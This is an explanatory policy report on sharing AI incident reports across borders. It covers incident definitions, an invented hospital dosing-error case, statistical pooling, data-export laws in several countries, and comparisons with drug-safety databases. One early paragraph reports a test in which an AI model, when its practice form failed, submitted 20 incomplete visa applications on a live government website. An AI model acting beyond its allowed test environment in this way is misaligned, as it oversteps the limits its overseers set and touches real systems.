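# Global AI incident reporting when data must stay inside national borders

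## What an international incident system would share, and why borders get in the way

AI incident reporting means recording how an AI system caused harm, or nearly did, and sending the account to someone who can learn from it. Airlines and hospitals have long done this with their own accidents. For AI, the practice is new and mostly national. Reports required by law go to the authorities of the country, state or bloc that passed the law, and they usually stay there.

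On 28 October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot in which willing countries would agree on common categories for AI incidents and look for a secure way to exchange reports. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), Wong argued that the lessons of a serious failure should not stay in one country or company. But a report detailed enough to explain a failure may well include a patient's notes, a company's confidential settings or a description of a weak point in somebody's network, and many countries restrict sending such information abroad.

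### Incidents, near misses, hazards and test results

According to its announcement, *Name it to tame it*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, spent more than 18 months on its definitions of AI incidents and hazards. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads to any of four kinds of harm: injury to health (including mental health), disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of human rights or of certain legal protections, and damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Near misses, which could have caused harm but did not, count as hazards.

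Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, separate incidents from hazards differently than the OECD does. They count near misses as incidents and use "hazard" only for a flaw in the system that exists before anything has happened. They also found no consensus definition as of July 2025. Without one, two countries sharing data could each report twelve incidents and mean quite different things. The OECD's distinction is easier to apply when counting incidents because it depends on whether harm occurred.

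Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) describes a harmless case. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and reported no compromise of its systems. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and events during training, testing and internal use. Otherwise, there may be no duty to report a revealing failure.

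An evaluation result records a deliberate test, including the model, the task, the conditions and what the model did. Testers can usually use imaginary people in their tests, so the result need not contain personal data, though it may describe a way around a model's safeguards. Test results cannot replace incident reports. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, point out that behaviour in controlled tests does not always predict behaviour after release. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, similarly argue for reporting after release because even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent all serious harm.

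### One invented report

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to draft discharge letters. The assistant changes a medicine's dose from half a milligram to five milligrams, and the patient is ill for four days. The hospital's report might look like this.

| Field | Invented entry | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Woman, 71, hospital number 20931, kidney disease | Personal data |
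| Place and date | A small district hospital, 3 March | Personal data when combined with the row above |
| Event | Tenfold dosing error in a letter; four days' illness | None of the three, once detached from the patient |
| System | Assistant's brand name; underlying model, version 4.1 | Usually none of the three |
| Vendor's settings | Full text of the hidden instructions to the model | Trade secret |
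| Log | The patient's notes and the assistant's draft | Personal data, perhaps trade secrets too |
| Access | The assistant's account can also place pharmacy orders without a password | Security information |
| Category | Harm to health; wrong output | None of the three |

In this invented case, the hospital writes half a milligram as 0,5 and the assistant dropped the decimal comma. Someone has to read the log to discover this, but the finding ("version 4.1 sometimes drops decimal commas") includes no patient data, trade secrets or network details. A tester in any other country can check it by entering a prescription for a fictional patient.

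### Why one country may see too little

Now suppose that nobody has read the log. Thirty countries use the assistant, and each ordinarily receives two reports a year of tenfold dosing errors, from all causes. Version 4.1 adds one more per country. Each national authority sees three reports where it expected two. If reports arrive independently, the number in a year follows the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, and the probability of three or more by chance alone is

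1 − e⁻²(1 + 2 + 2) ≈ 0.32.

An authority that investigated every rise of this size would be responding to chance variation about one year in three. Together, the thirty countries have 90 reports against an expected 60, and chance alone would produce 90 or more only about once in 5,500 such years. To make this comparison, each country had to send only its count for the year and the count it normally expects. Real reports are harder to combine because countries differ in how much they report and how they classify it, but this arithmetic is the basic reason for pooling.

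Another reason to share incident data is that knowledge about a single event may be scattered. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States, where air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that others had already submitted. In AI, the parties who hold the information may be in different countries. For example, a hospital may know what happened to the patient, while the vendor has the system's settings and the developer knows what changed between versions 4.0 and 4.1. Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, raised this as a worry for countries like Singapore, which may come to depend on AI built and run elsewhere and have little ability to examine it after a failure. Sharing only incident counts would not let these parties piece together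 what happened.

Sometimes the developer's half is missing because people can download openly available models and run them on their own machines, where the developer can't observe them. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) call for independent reporting that covers such models and the agents people build with AI, which are programs that take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. They write that developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for agents by early 2026.

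### What the laws catch

A localisation law requires holders of certain data to store or process it inside the country. A transfer restriction lets the data leave on stated conditions, such as the patient's consent or a contract with set terms signed by the recipient. For the hospital, a transfer restriction means paperwork and sometimes a refusal. Under a strict localisation law, the hospital cannot send the data abroad even with the paperwork, though a milder law may only require that a copy stay in the country.

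Much then depends on how easily someone could identify the patient from the record. If the hospital replaces her name and number with a code and keeps the key, the data are pseudonymised, and someone can still reverse the code and find her. Data are anonymised only when nobody can reasonably identify the person, and deleting the code is not enough to achieve that. Neighbours could still recognise a 71-year-old woman with kidney disease who left a small hospital on 3 March. The hospital would have to generalise the entry to something like "patient over 65, first quarter", which would remove some medically useful detail. A plain count, such as "three dosing errors with version 4.1, first quarter", contains no individual records, but a count of one from a small district can still point to a particular person. Data holders therefore often withhold any number below a set threshold, a practice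 called small-cell suppression.

All of this protects the patient, but the vendor's hidden instructions and the pharmacy account without a password remain just as sensitive after the hospital has removed everything that identifies her.

### Three ways to arrange the data

The simplest design is one central database of full records. Each country has a national centre that receives reports and decides what to pass abroad, and in this design it sends everything to a single international office. Analysts there can read the log, notice the comma and search all the other reports for the same mistake, even though nobody had thought of commas when the reports came in. They can also match the hospital's report to the developer's report of the same event and avoid counting it twice. But this design conflicts with every law just described, and it gathers patients' notes, trade secrets and network weaknesses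 in one place, so a single break-in could expose them all.

A central database of stripped records requires countries to share less. For each event, the national centre removes or blurs the sensitive fields and sends a short coded entry. Drug-safety monitoring works roughly this way, using individual case safety reports, which are standard records of one patient's suspected reaction. The office can count events by model, version and type of harm, and look for a signal, meaning information that suggests a new or changed link between a product and a harm and is strong enough to justify investigation. It would learn about the comma only if someone in the hospital's own country had already found it and the form had a field for it. The choice of fields therefore matters a great deal, and the OECD has proposed a common framework of 29 criteria that countries can adapt to their own law.

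In federated analysis the records stay where they are and the question travels. The office sends each national centre the same query, say the number of dosing errors with version 4.1 and with version 4.0, and each centre runs it on its own full records and returns the totals. The query can reach details that a stripped record would have lost, including whether the prescription contained a decimal comma, but somebody has to suspect the comma first. The centres must also store their records in compatible form, or the same query will count different things. Where even totals are sensitive, a cryptographic method called secure aggregation can reveal the sum across countries without any one country's number, and differential privacy adds measured random noise so that the result gives away little about any single record. (Wei and Heim use "federated" in another sense, for a reporting standard that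 many organisations share.)

### Why drug safety is the comparison

Drug regulators have faced a version of this problem since the 1960s. The German company Chemie Grünenthal released thalidomide as a sedative in the late 1950s, and doctors soon prescribed it for morning sickness. Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, writes that it reached 46 countries under different names, including Contergan in Germany and Distaval in Britain and Australia. More than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations. In 1961 the doctors Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia independently identified the drug as the cause.

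Doctors noticed thalidomide's harm without an international database because the malformations were so striking. The failure across borders came afterwards, when the drug stayed on sale in Canada until March 1962, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Thalidomide in Canada*, although West Germany and the United Kingdom had withdrawn it by the end of December 1961. The Thalidomide Victims Association of Canada maintains in *The Canadian Tragedy*, a bitter account by an interested party, that the Canadian government already knew of the suspicions. In August 1962, India's deputy health minister told parliament that the government had cancelled an importer's licence because of toxic effects recorded in other countries, according to newspaper reports cited in *A history of thalidomide in India*. A short warning from abroad was enough for India to act. If the association is right, Canada had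 been warned too, and better data sharing would not have prevented its delay.

The disaster led governments to go beyond warnings and set up a permanent monitoring programme. According to WHO's *The Importance of Pharmacovigilance* (2002), the World Health Assembly passed a resolution in 1963 on spreading news of adverse reactions quickly, and a pilot project followed in 1968 with ten national centres, which had grown to 67 by 2002. The programme now has more than 170 full and associate members. Its purpose, according to *The WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring* by the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs it, is to alert countries to patterns of harm that their local data alone might not show. The reasoning is the same as in the thirty-country calculation, but applied to side effects less obvious than thalidomide's. The ten founding countries already had national reporting systems,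 according to *WHODrug*, a history of the programme's dictionary of medicines, whereas many countries have no such system for AI.

A widely used AI model is similar in that it is one product used in many countries under different names, because other companies build it into their own products. A health ministry with complaints about a letter-writing assistant and a court service with complaints about a translation tool may be looking at the same model without knowing it.

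AI fits the pattern badly in other respects. A tablet keeps its formula for years, but a developer may replace a model within months, and the vendor may rewrite its hidden instructions in between. A signal about version 4.1 could therefore arrive after everyone has moved to 4.3. Exposure is also harder to count. Vargesson writes that nobody will ever know exactly how many women took thalidomide, but the unit in that case is at least clear. For AI, it might be users, conversations, or hours of unsupervised work by an agent. Without an agreed unit, a rise from 60 reports to 90 could mean that the new version is worse, or just that more hospitals bought it.

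Secrecy is another obstacle, because an account of how an AI agent got into a network, unlike an account of a rash, may show an enemy how to do the same. Governments have begun to treat such reports as security matters. Hoefer reports that the White House's AI task force put a defence official, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, in charge of designing how American developers flag breaches and other incidents to the government. Wong's proposal also says that any exchange should respect legitimate security and commercial sensitivities, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Read broadly, that exception could cover most of the rows in the hospital's table.

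A tester can rerun the same AI model on an imaginary patient as many times as necessary, provided the old version is still available, whereas a doctor can seldom repeat a severe reaction on purpose. Hospitals might therefore share some lessons as tests for others to run, while the original records stay in the hospital. It is uncertain how often a test would be enough, or a warning, a count or a full log, and the answer may depend on the kind of failure. The question for every law, database and experiment in this field is therefore what must cross a border for a given kind of learning to happen.

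## What data laws forbid and permit

What the hypothetical hospital may send abroad depends on where the hospital is, what it leaves in the report and who will receive it. The recipient can matter as much as the content. Chinese law treats a foreign enforcement agency differently from a foreign software company, even when both request the same file, and American rules treat a recipient in Beijing differently from one in Paris.

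### China

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 offers three main routes for sending personal information abroad. An organisation can pass a security assessment by the internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China), sign a standard contract with the recipient, or obtain certification from an approved body. The route depends on how much personal information the organisation handles, whether the data count as "important", and whether it runs critical information infrastructure, according to China Briefing's *China Adopts New Regulations to Facilitate Cross-Border Data Flows*. Operators of such infrastructure must also store personal information inside China.

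In March 2024 the regulator relaxed these requirements for smaller exporters. The thresholds below come from Hao's (2024) English version of *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* and apply to organisations that do not run critical infrastructure. The count towards each threshold restarts every 1 January.

| People whose data the organisation sends abroad | Ordinary personal information | Sensitive personal information |
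|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10,000 | No procedure | Contract or certification |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | No procedure | Security assessment |
| 100,000 to 1 million | Contract or certification | Security assessment |
| 1 million or more | Security assessment | Security assessment |

Health information is sensitive under Chinese law, so the relaxation barely helps the hospital. Exporting even one patient's notes still requires a contract or certification, and the hospital must also inform the patient, obtain consent where the law requires it and assess the privacy risks. But a hospital with three dosing errors a year will stay far below the 10,000 patients that trigger a security assessment. A Chinese national centre might face stricter rules, because Article 36 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires state bodies to store in China the personal information they handle and to carry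 out a security assessment before exporting any of it, however few people it covers.

The 2024 provisions waive all three routes when an organisation must send personal information abroad in an emergency to protect someone's life, health or property. A hospital could plausibly use this waiver to warn a foreign vendor that its assistant is still multiplying doses by ten. The waiver would be hard to apply to routine monthly reports.

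Even an incident report that identifies no patient may need a security assessment before it leaves China, because China requires one for exporting "important data", whether or not the data identify anyone. Regulations in force since January 2025 define important data, roughly, as data whose alteration, leak or misuse could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. Under the 2024 provisions, an organisation need not seek an assessment for important data unless the authorities have notified it or publicly announced that the data are important. This makes the category more predictable, but the authorities could still announce at any time that records of AI failures in hospitals or power stations qualify.

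The broadest restriction depends on who receives the data. Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval, with fines of up to five million yuan in serious cases. The Personal Information Protection Law repeats the ban for personal information. The Data Security Law defines data as any record of information, so on a literal reading even a note saying "version 4.1, three errors" needs approval if it goes to such a body. Neither statute defines "law-enforcement body". The term probably excludes a purely technical secretariat but might well include a foreign AI regulator that can fine companies. A Chinese hospital's lawyers would therefore have good reason to worry about reporting to an international office that shares everything with its members' regulators.

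China's 2021 regulations on vulnerabilities in network products, including software, also forbid giving unpublished vulnerability information to any foreign organisation or person except the product's provider. If the assistant's ability to order medicines without a password counts as a vulnerability, the hospital may tell the foreign vendor about it but not a foreign safety institute.

### Russia, India and Vietnam

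Russia combines localisation with a transfer restriction. Its Law on Personal Data requires anyone who collects Russian citizens' data to record and store that data in databases in Russia, and since July 2025 it has expressly barred the use of foreign databases for this initial recording and storage. A copy may then be sent abroad, but the exporter must first notify Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, which can prohibit or limit the transfer on grounds that include defence and state security.

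Section 16 of India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 lets organisations export personal data to any country except those the government names. The 2025 Rules add that exporters must meet any conditions the government sets for making personal data available to a foreign state or a body under its control, which could cover a foreign incident centre. The government can also order large data holders to keep specified personal data in India. The Rules gave organisations 18 months, until May 2027, to prepare for these duties. The Act exempts research and statistical work that meets official standards and leads to no decision about a particular person, and this exemption would suit incident monitoring fairly well.

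Vietnam's Law on Personal Data Protection, in force since January 2026, requires exporters of personal data to file an impact assessment within 60 days of the first transfer. It exempts transfers by competent state agencies, so a Vietnamese national centre could export data more easily than a hospital could. The opposite is true in China. Vietnam's separate Law on Data restricts exports of "important" and "core" data, whether or not the data concern a person.

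### The European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not require organisations to store personal data in their own country, and the data can move freely among member states. Chapter V restricts transfers to other countries, which are simplest when the European Commission has found that the destination protects personal data adequately. For the United States, that finding covers only companies that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, so a French hospital could not rely on it to send personal data to an American government agency. *Navigating the European Union's AI and health data framework* (Scott, 2026) reports that the framework's legality is also not fully settled in the EU courts.

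Elsewhere the exporter needs safeguards, usually standard contractual clauses that the recipient signs. Public bodies can also use a binding agreement, or an administrative arrangement that a data protection authority has approved. European securities regulators have had such an arrangement for exchanging personal data with foreign counterparts since 2019. It is probably the closest model for national AI incident centres, though it took years to negotiate.

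Without adequacy or safeguards, an exporter can try the exceptions in Article 49. One allows transfers necessary for important reasons of public interest. Learning from dangerous AI failures could count as such a reason, but only if EU law or the law of the exporter's own member state recognises the interest. In 2018 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, advised that a foreign government's aim does not qualify merely because Europeans share it in the abstract. An international agreement to cooperate towards the aim would help show that the exception applies. The EDPB also warned against using the exception for large, systematic transfers, so the exception might cover one urgent report but would be a poor basis for a permanent database.

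The GDPR allows the use of health data on public-health grounds, including to ensure high safety standards for medicines and medical devices, provided a law sets suitable protections. The regulation governing the European Medicines Agency requires the agency to make all reports of suspected adverse reactions in the EU available to the World Health Organization. The EU's AI Act provides for reports of serious incidents to authorities inside the bloc, but contains no similar requirement to share them with an international body.

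EU law allows some health data to leave the EU. It provides for drug-reaction reports to be sent abroad for pooling, and Scott accepts that contractual clauses remain available and that transfers of health data to the United States are currently permissible. Scott still thinks pooling health data across the EU's border has become a legal liability, and that mixing European with foreign health data will inevitably breach the GDPR, the AI Act or the European Health Data Space Regulation. "Inevitably" is too strong, but the European Health Data Space Regulation is moving researchers towards analysing health records inside secure European computing environments rather than taking copies away.

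### When a coded record stops being personal

All these conditions apply only to personal data. Sometimes the recipient of a record can't identify anyone from it, but someone else keeps the key that links it to a person. The EU's highest court addressed whether such a record is still personal data in September 2025, in a case about a failed bank.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that winds up failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on whether they deserved compensation. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them. The SRB went to court, arguing that the comments were not personal data for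 Deloitte because it had no key to match the codes to names.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for everyone, according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). Under the full text, available from Lexploria, the data are not personal for a recipient if it cannot undo the protective measures and those measures actually prevent it from identifying people by other means, such as comparing the data with other information. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) still lost on the point that started the dispute, its duty to tell people who might receive their data. That duty applies when an organisation collects the data, and at that moment the SRB knew who everyone was. The case concerned the data law for EU institutions, but the court noted that its definition of personal data is essentially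 the same as the GDPR's.

The ruling is less helpful in the hospital case than it first appears. An international office that received "woman, 71, kidney disease, small district hospital, 3 March" might identify her from a local news story, in which case the record would be personal data for the office too. "Patient over 65, first quarter" would probably not be. However, the court held that data which do not identify anyone to one organisation can become personal when that organisation gives them to someone with reasonable means of identifying the person, and that they are then indirectly personal for the sender as well. The assistant's vendor needs the report most, but it may hold the original logs and could match even the vaguer entry to a patient within minutes.

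The EDPB's July 2026 draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), applies the ruling to several situations an incident system would meet. If a hospital sends coded extracts to an independent research institute, whether the extracts are personal data for the institute depends on its own ability to identify patients. If the recipient only processes data on the sender's behalf, the extracts remain personal data for both. An international office that sets its own research questions could therefore be in a better legal position than one that follows national centres' instructions. Publishing incident data is riskier. The EDPB cites an earlier case in which judges considered what investigative journalists could work out from a press release, and a public incident database would have similar readers.

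The EDPB proposes three tests for anonymity. Roughly, nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to other data about that person or infer something new about them. Data that fails one of the tests may still be anonymous, but it needs further analysis. In its draft, the EDPB also warns that detailed individual records with many fields are the easiest to re-identify. An investigator would need those same records to find an error like the missing decimal comma.

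The ruling also leaves open whether Chapter V applies to an export when the record is personal data for the European sender but not for the foreign recipient, since the judges decided only what the SRB had to tell people. A cautious hospital would sign the contractual clauses anyway. It would also mention foreign AI safety bodies in its privacy notice from the start, because it can't know which patient an AI system will harm.

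The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would have changed the GDPR's definition of personal data to say that information is not necessarily personal for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. The EDPB and the EDPS objected that a definition should state what personal data are, not what they are not, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. Member states had opposed the change since February 2026, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, and they left it out of the position they agreed on 21 October. They want new provisions on pseudonymisation instead. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the agreed position, and the European Parliament expects to agree its own in February 2027, according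 to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Until Parliament and the member states negotiate a text, the existing definition applies, as the court interpreted it in the SRB case.

### The United States

The United States has no general localisation law. Its health-privacy rule, HIPAA, limits what a hospital may disclose to anyone, at home or abroad. One exception lets hospitals report an adverse event to the company responsible for the product involved, if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates that product. Another lets them report injuries to a public health authority and, at that authority's direction, to foreign officials working with it. An incident involving a letter-writing assistant that the FDA does not regulate falls outside the first exception but might fit the second.

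The main US federal restriction on cross-border data is a Justice Department rule, 28 CFR Part 202. It took effect on 8 April 2025 and was still in the federal code in July 2026, according to the eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*. The rule prohibits or restricts certain commercial dealings that would give six "countries of concern", or people and companies tied to them, access to Americans' sensitive personal data in bulk. CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule* lists the six as China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. Bulk means records on at least 10,000 people over twelve months for health data, and more than 100 people for human genomes. Some data linked to the government have no minimum.

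Unlike the GDPR, the rule counts even anonymised or encrypted data towards these thresholds. The Justice Department is concerned that a hostile government could re-identify people or study the population as a whole, and deleting names does not remove that risk.

Drug safety has its own exemptions. In the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, section 202.510 lets an American company send data to a regulator in a country of concern when this is necessary to get or keep approval for a medicine or device there. This includes data from monitoring the product after its release. The company must remove or code patients' identities, leave out anything the regulator does not reasonably need to judge safety and effectiveness, and keep records of the transfer. The exemption does not apply if the regulator insists on names. It also does not cover a contractor in the country of concern that the company hires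 only for convenience, to store and organise the files. Section 202.511 separately exempts collecting and processing drug-safety and other post-marketing data necessary to support or maintain an FDA authorisation, again with identities removed or coded.

None of the rule's eleven exemptions mentions AI incidents, but some could cover them. The exemptions that apply to a pacemaker also apply to an AI product that the FDA has authorised as a medical device, but probably not to the hospital's assistant, which only drafts letters. The rule also lets banks share bulk customer data with banks in countries of concern to identify fraud, even when the sharing is voluntary. An AI agent that tricked a bank's customers might therefore be easier to discuss with Chinese counterparts than one that harmed patients.

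Two broader exemptions matter more. One covers the official business of the US government, including the work of its contractors and grantees, so a federal incident centre could pass on reports that a private company could not. The other covers transfers that federal law or an international agreement requires or authorises. The rule's examples of such agreements include the International Health Regulations, and it separately names the global influenza surveillance system. An AI incident agreement to which the United States was a party could presumably qualify without any change to the rule.

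Many exchanges would not trigger the rule. A report of three dosing errors falls far below the threshold of 10,000 patients, and giving a report to a foreign safety institute for free may not be a commercial dealing. A swap of reports is less clear, since each side receives something of value. The Federal Register's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) also includes provisions on data sales to foreign buyers outside the six countries who might pass the data on. An American company licensing a large set of incident records to an office in Geneva would need the office to promise not to resell them or give a country of concern similar commercial access. That promise would be awkward for an office with China among its members.

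### The hospital's report, field by field

The table shows how these laws apply to the invented report if the European hospital sends it to a recipient outside the EU, the Chinese hospital to a foreign body with no enforcement powers, and the American hospital to a recipient in a country of concern.

| Field | From the EU | From China | From the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | GDPR transfer conditions | Contract or certification, even for one patient | Part 202 in commercial dealings, from 10,000 patients |
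| Place and date | Personal if they help to identify the patient | Same | Treated with the patient's record |
| Event, detached from the patient | Outside the GDPR | Free unless declared important | May still count towards the 10,000 |
| System and version | Usually free | Free unless declared important | Usually free |
| Vendor's hidden instructions | Trade-secret law and contracts | The same, plus any important-data rules | Trade-secret law and contracts |
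| Log | Conditions for both patient and vendor | Conditions for both patient and vendor | Conditions for both patient and vendor |
| Access without a password | Member states' security laws | Unpublished product flaw: to the provider only | Classification and export controls, if they apply |
| Category and yearly count | Outside the GDPR if nobody is identifiable | Free unless declared important | Usually free |

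If the Chinese hospital were writing to a foreign enforcement agency, every entry in its column would change to "official approval". Russian personal-data law and the Indian Act would mainly affect the fields for the patient, the place and date, and the log. Vietnamese law would also affect these fields, and its important-data rules could apply to the others.

### Privacy or secrecy

Privacy law is arguably the main obstacle. In Europe and China, it applies even when an incident involves only one patient, and it protects the log, where investigators are likely to find the cause of an unfamiliar failure. The hospital must comply before anyone knows whether the report contains a lesson worth the effort. A small hospital with no specialist lawyer may decide not to send anything, even where a lawful route exists.

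Yet privacy law also lets the hospital share what it learned if it removes anything that could identify a person. Neither the decimal-comma finding nor a sufficiently large count is personal data anywhere. Secrecy and security rules often have no equivalent option, because the lesson itself may be the sensitive part, as with the pharmacy orders that need no password. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also lets member states withhold information if they consider its disclosure contrary to their essential security interests. Member states are similarly cautious about cybersecurity reports within the EU. White reports that they rejected the Commission's plan for a single EU entry point for these reports and want national ones, although they support common provisions on cross-border notifications.

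Legislators can write exceptions for incident reports into security law. American export controls on the technology behind hacking tools exempt information exchanged to report a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, provided it goes to those responsible for making or coordinating the repair. An FDA regulation lets the agency share companies' confidential commercial information with foreign counterparts that promise in writing to protect it, though trade secrets have stronger protection. Without such permission, a federal official who passed on the vendor's hidden instructions could face prosecution under the Trade Secrets Act. AI laws are beginning to include clauses on confidential exchange with foreign regulators.

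Whether privacy law or secrecy is the bigger obstacle therefore depends on what information has to cross borders. Privacy law is a serious barrier to sharing full logs, and security law may add another. For counts, warnings and findings that a tester can reproduce, privacy law is mostly manageable and secrecy is the harder problem, especially when the incident concerns a network or a weapon. An international system's early exchanges would probably be mostly of this lighter kind, so secrecy would limit what governments could do soon more than privacy law would. This assumes that removing identifying details from a record protects the person it describes, which re-identification experiments put in some doubt.

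Chinese, European and American laws all include provisions for international agreements. China's ban on giving data to foreign enforcement bodies provides for requests made under treaties or on the basis of reciprocity. The GDPR accepts binding agreements between public bodies as a safeguard, and the American rule exempts transfers under agreements to which the United States is a party. A voluntary pilot like the one Singapore has proposed might not qualify under any of these provisions. Its members could begin by sharing incident counts and reproducible findings, but they might need a formal agreement before exchanging logs.

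## What drug-safety databases show about pooling reports

China, Russia, India and the EU's member states all restrict exports of personal data, yet all send reports of drug reactions to VigiBase, a database in Sweden that the Uppsala Monitoring Centre runs for the WHO. VigiBase is a working example of a central database of stripped records. It has operated for more than half a century, which has provided plenty of evidence about what such a database can find and what information is lost before reports reach it.

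### From the hospital to Uppsala

Suppose the invented 71-year-old patient who received ten times her proper dose was taking colchicine, a gout drug, and it gave her diarrhoea and vomiting for four days. The hospital could report her case today, because drug-safety systems accept reports of overdoses and prescribing mistakes as well as ordinary side effects.

A valid report needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. The patient's age, sex or initials are enough to count as identification, because the aim is only to establish that the patient exists. The rule keeps out rumours such as "colchicine makes people ill" without requiring a full medical history from a busy doctor.

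The hospital can report to its national medicines authority or to the company that sells the drug. In the EU, both routes lead to EudraVigilance, the database that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs for the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The sender fills in an electronic form called E2B(R3), a standard from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), a body in which regulators and drug companies agree on technical rules. EudraVigilance has required this format since 30 June 2022, according to EMA's *Electronic reporting to EudraVigilance* (2026).

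Many E2B(R3) fields accept a code that explains why they are empty. UNK means the sender does not know the information, while MSK ("masked") means the sender knows it but is withholding it for privacy. An investigator can telephone the sender about a masked field but would waste time asking about an unknown one. An AI incident form could also use MSK for privacy, and probably separate codes for trade secrets and security.

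EMA's *Considerations on the international transfer of personal (health) data in ICSRs/SUSARs* (2026), a training module, explains which fields senders should withhold. EMA and the national authorities checked whether regulators need each field on the form to find signals, detect duplicates or process the report. They chose 13 fields to mask and another 11 to leave blank, because the format has no privacy code for those 11. Fields that regulators need stay in, even if they could help identify the patient.

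This common policy dates from July 2025, seven years after the GDPR took effect. EMA drew it up after the European Data Protection Supervisor audited EudraVigilance in 2023 and recommended one, according to an EMA presentation (2024). A pooled database can therefore run for a long time before its members agree on what to remove, although this delay is not a good model to follow.

Somebody also has to turn the doctor's words into codes. *Analysis of interstitial lung disease in pharmacovigilance databases* describes MedDRA, the five-level medical dictionary used to code reactions. "Loose stools" is at the lowest level, under the preferred term "diarrhoea", and the top level contains broad classes such as "gastrointestinal disorders". VigiBase codes medicines with WHODrug, which links brand names to active substances, so reports about Contergan and Distaval both count as reports about thalidomide.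 AI would need a similar dictionary linking each product to its underlying model and version, and its editors would have to update it far more often.

EMA then forwards the report to Uppsala, as EU law requires. It has done this regularly since 2017, according to EMA's *Transfer of data on suspected adverse reactions to WHO*. Outside the EEA, the national centre sends its reports itself. Reports in VigiBase no longer include the patient's initials, and the national centre often holds much more about the case than Uppsala does, according to Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*. The VigiBase record can still be quite detailed, with age, sex, country, every drug and reaction, and often exact dates. Researchers usually call these records anonymised, but some might well fail the tests in the EDPB's draft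 guidelines.

By this point, the report probably no longer mentions the AI assistant. E2B(R3) has no dedicated field for the software that drafted a discharge letter. A careful pharmacist might mention it in the narrative, the free-text account of what happened, but if the narrative stays in the country, Uppsala receives what looks like a report of an ordinary colchicine overdose. VigiBase may already contain AI-caused errors recorded this way. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) reports that medication errors and similar problems rose from 1.3% of what the Americas reported before 2015 to 5.0% afterwards. Panajotovikj and Mestres suspect changes in coding and awareness, and most of that period predates AI assistants. Still, nobody could use the coded fields to check whether AI caused any of the errors.

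### How much each part of the world sends

VigiBase held 42.4 million reports at the end of 2025, or 39.5 million after Panajotovikj and Mestres removed suspected duplicates. EudraVigilance held 31.2 million reports covering about 17.9 million cases, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). It has far more reports than cases because it counts each follow-up message as another report, whereas VigiBase merges linked follow-ups into one. The fairer comparison is therefore between VigiBase's 39.5 million reports and EudraVigilance's 17.9 million cases, though many cases are in both databases.

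About 160 countries have contributed reports to VigiBase, but in very unequal numbers. The shares below, from Panajotovikj and Mestres, exclude reports on COVID-19 vaccines, which make up 13.9% of the database and would distort the comparison.

| WHO region | Share of VigiBase reports |
|---|---|
| Americas | 43.7% |
| Europe | 26.7% |
| Western Pacific (including China, Japan and South Korea) | 21.1% |
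| South-East Asia (including India) | 4.1% |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 2.9% |
| Africa | 1.6% |

The African Region has roughly 15% of the world's people. A harm that mainly affects African patients, perhaps because of a local drug combination or a common infection, could easily go unnoticed in a pool like this. EudraVigilance is designed to focus on Europe, although companies must also send it reports of serious reactions from elsewhere to medicines they sell in the EU.

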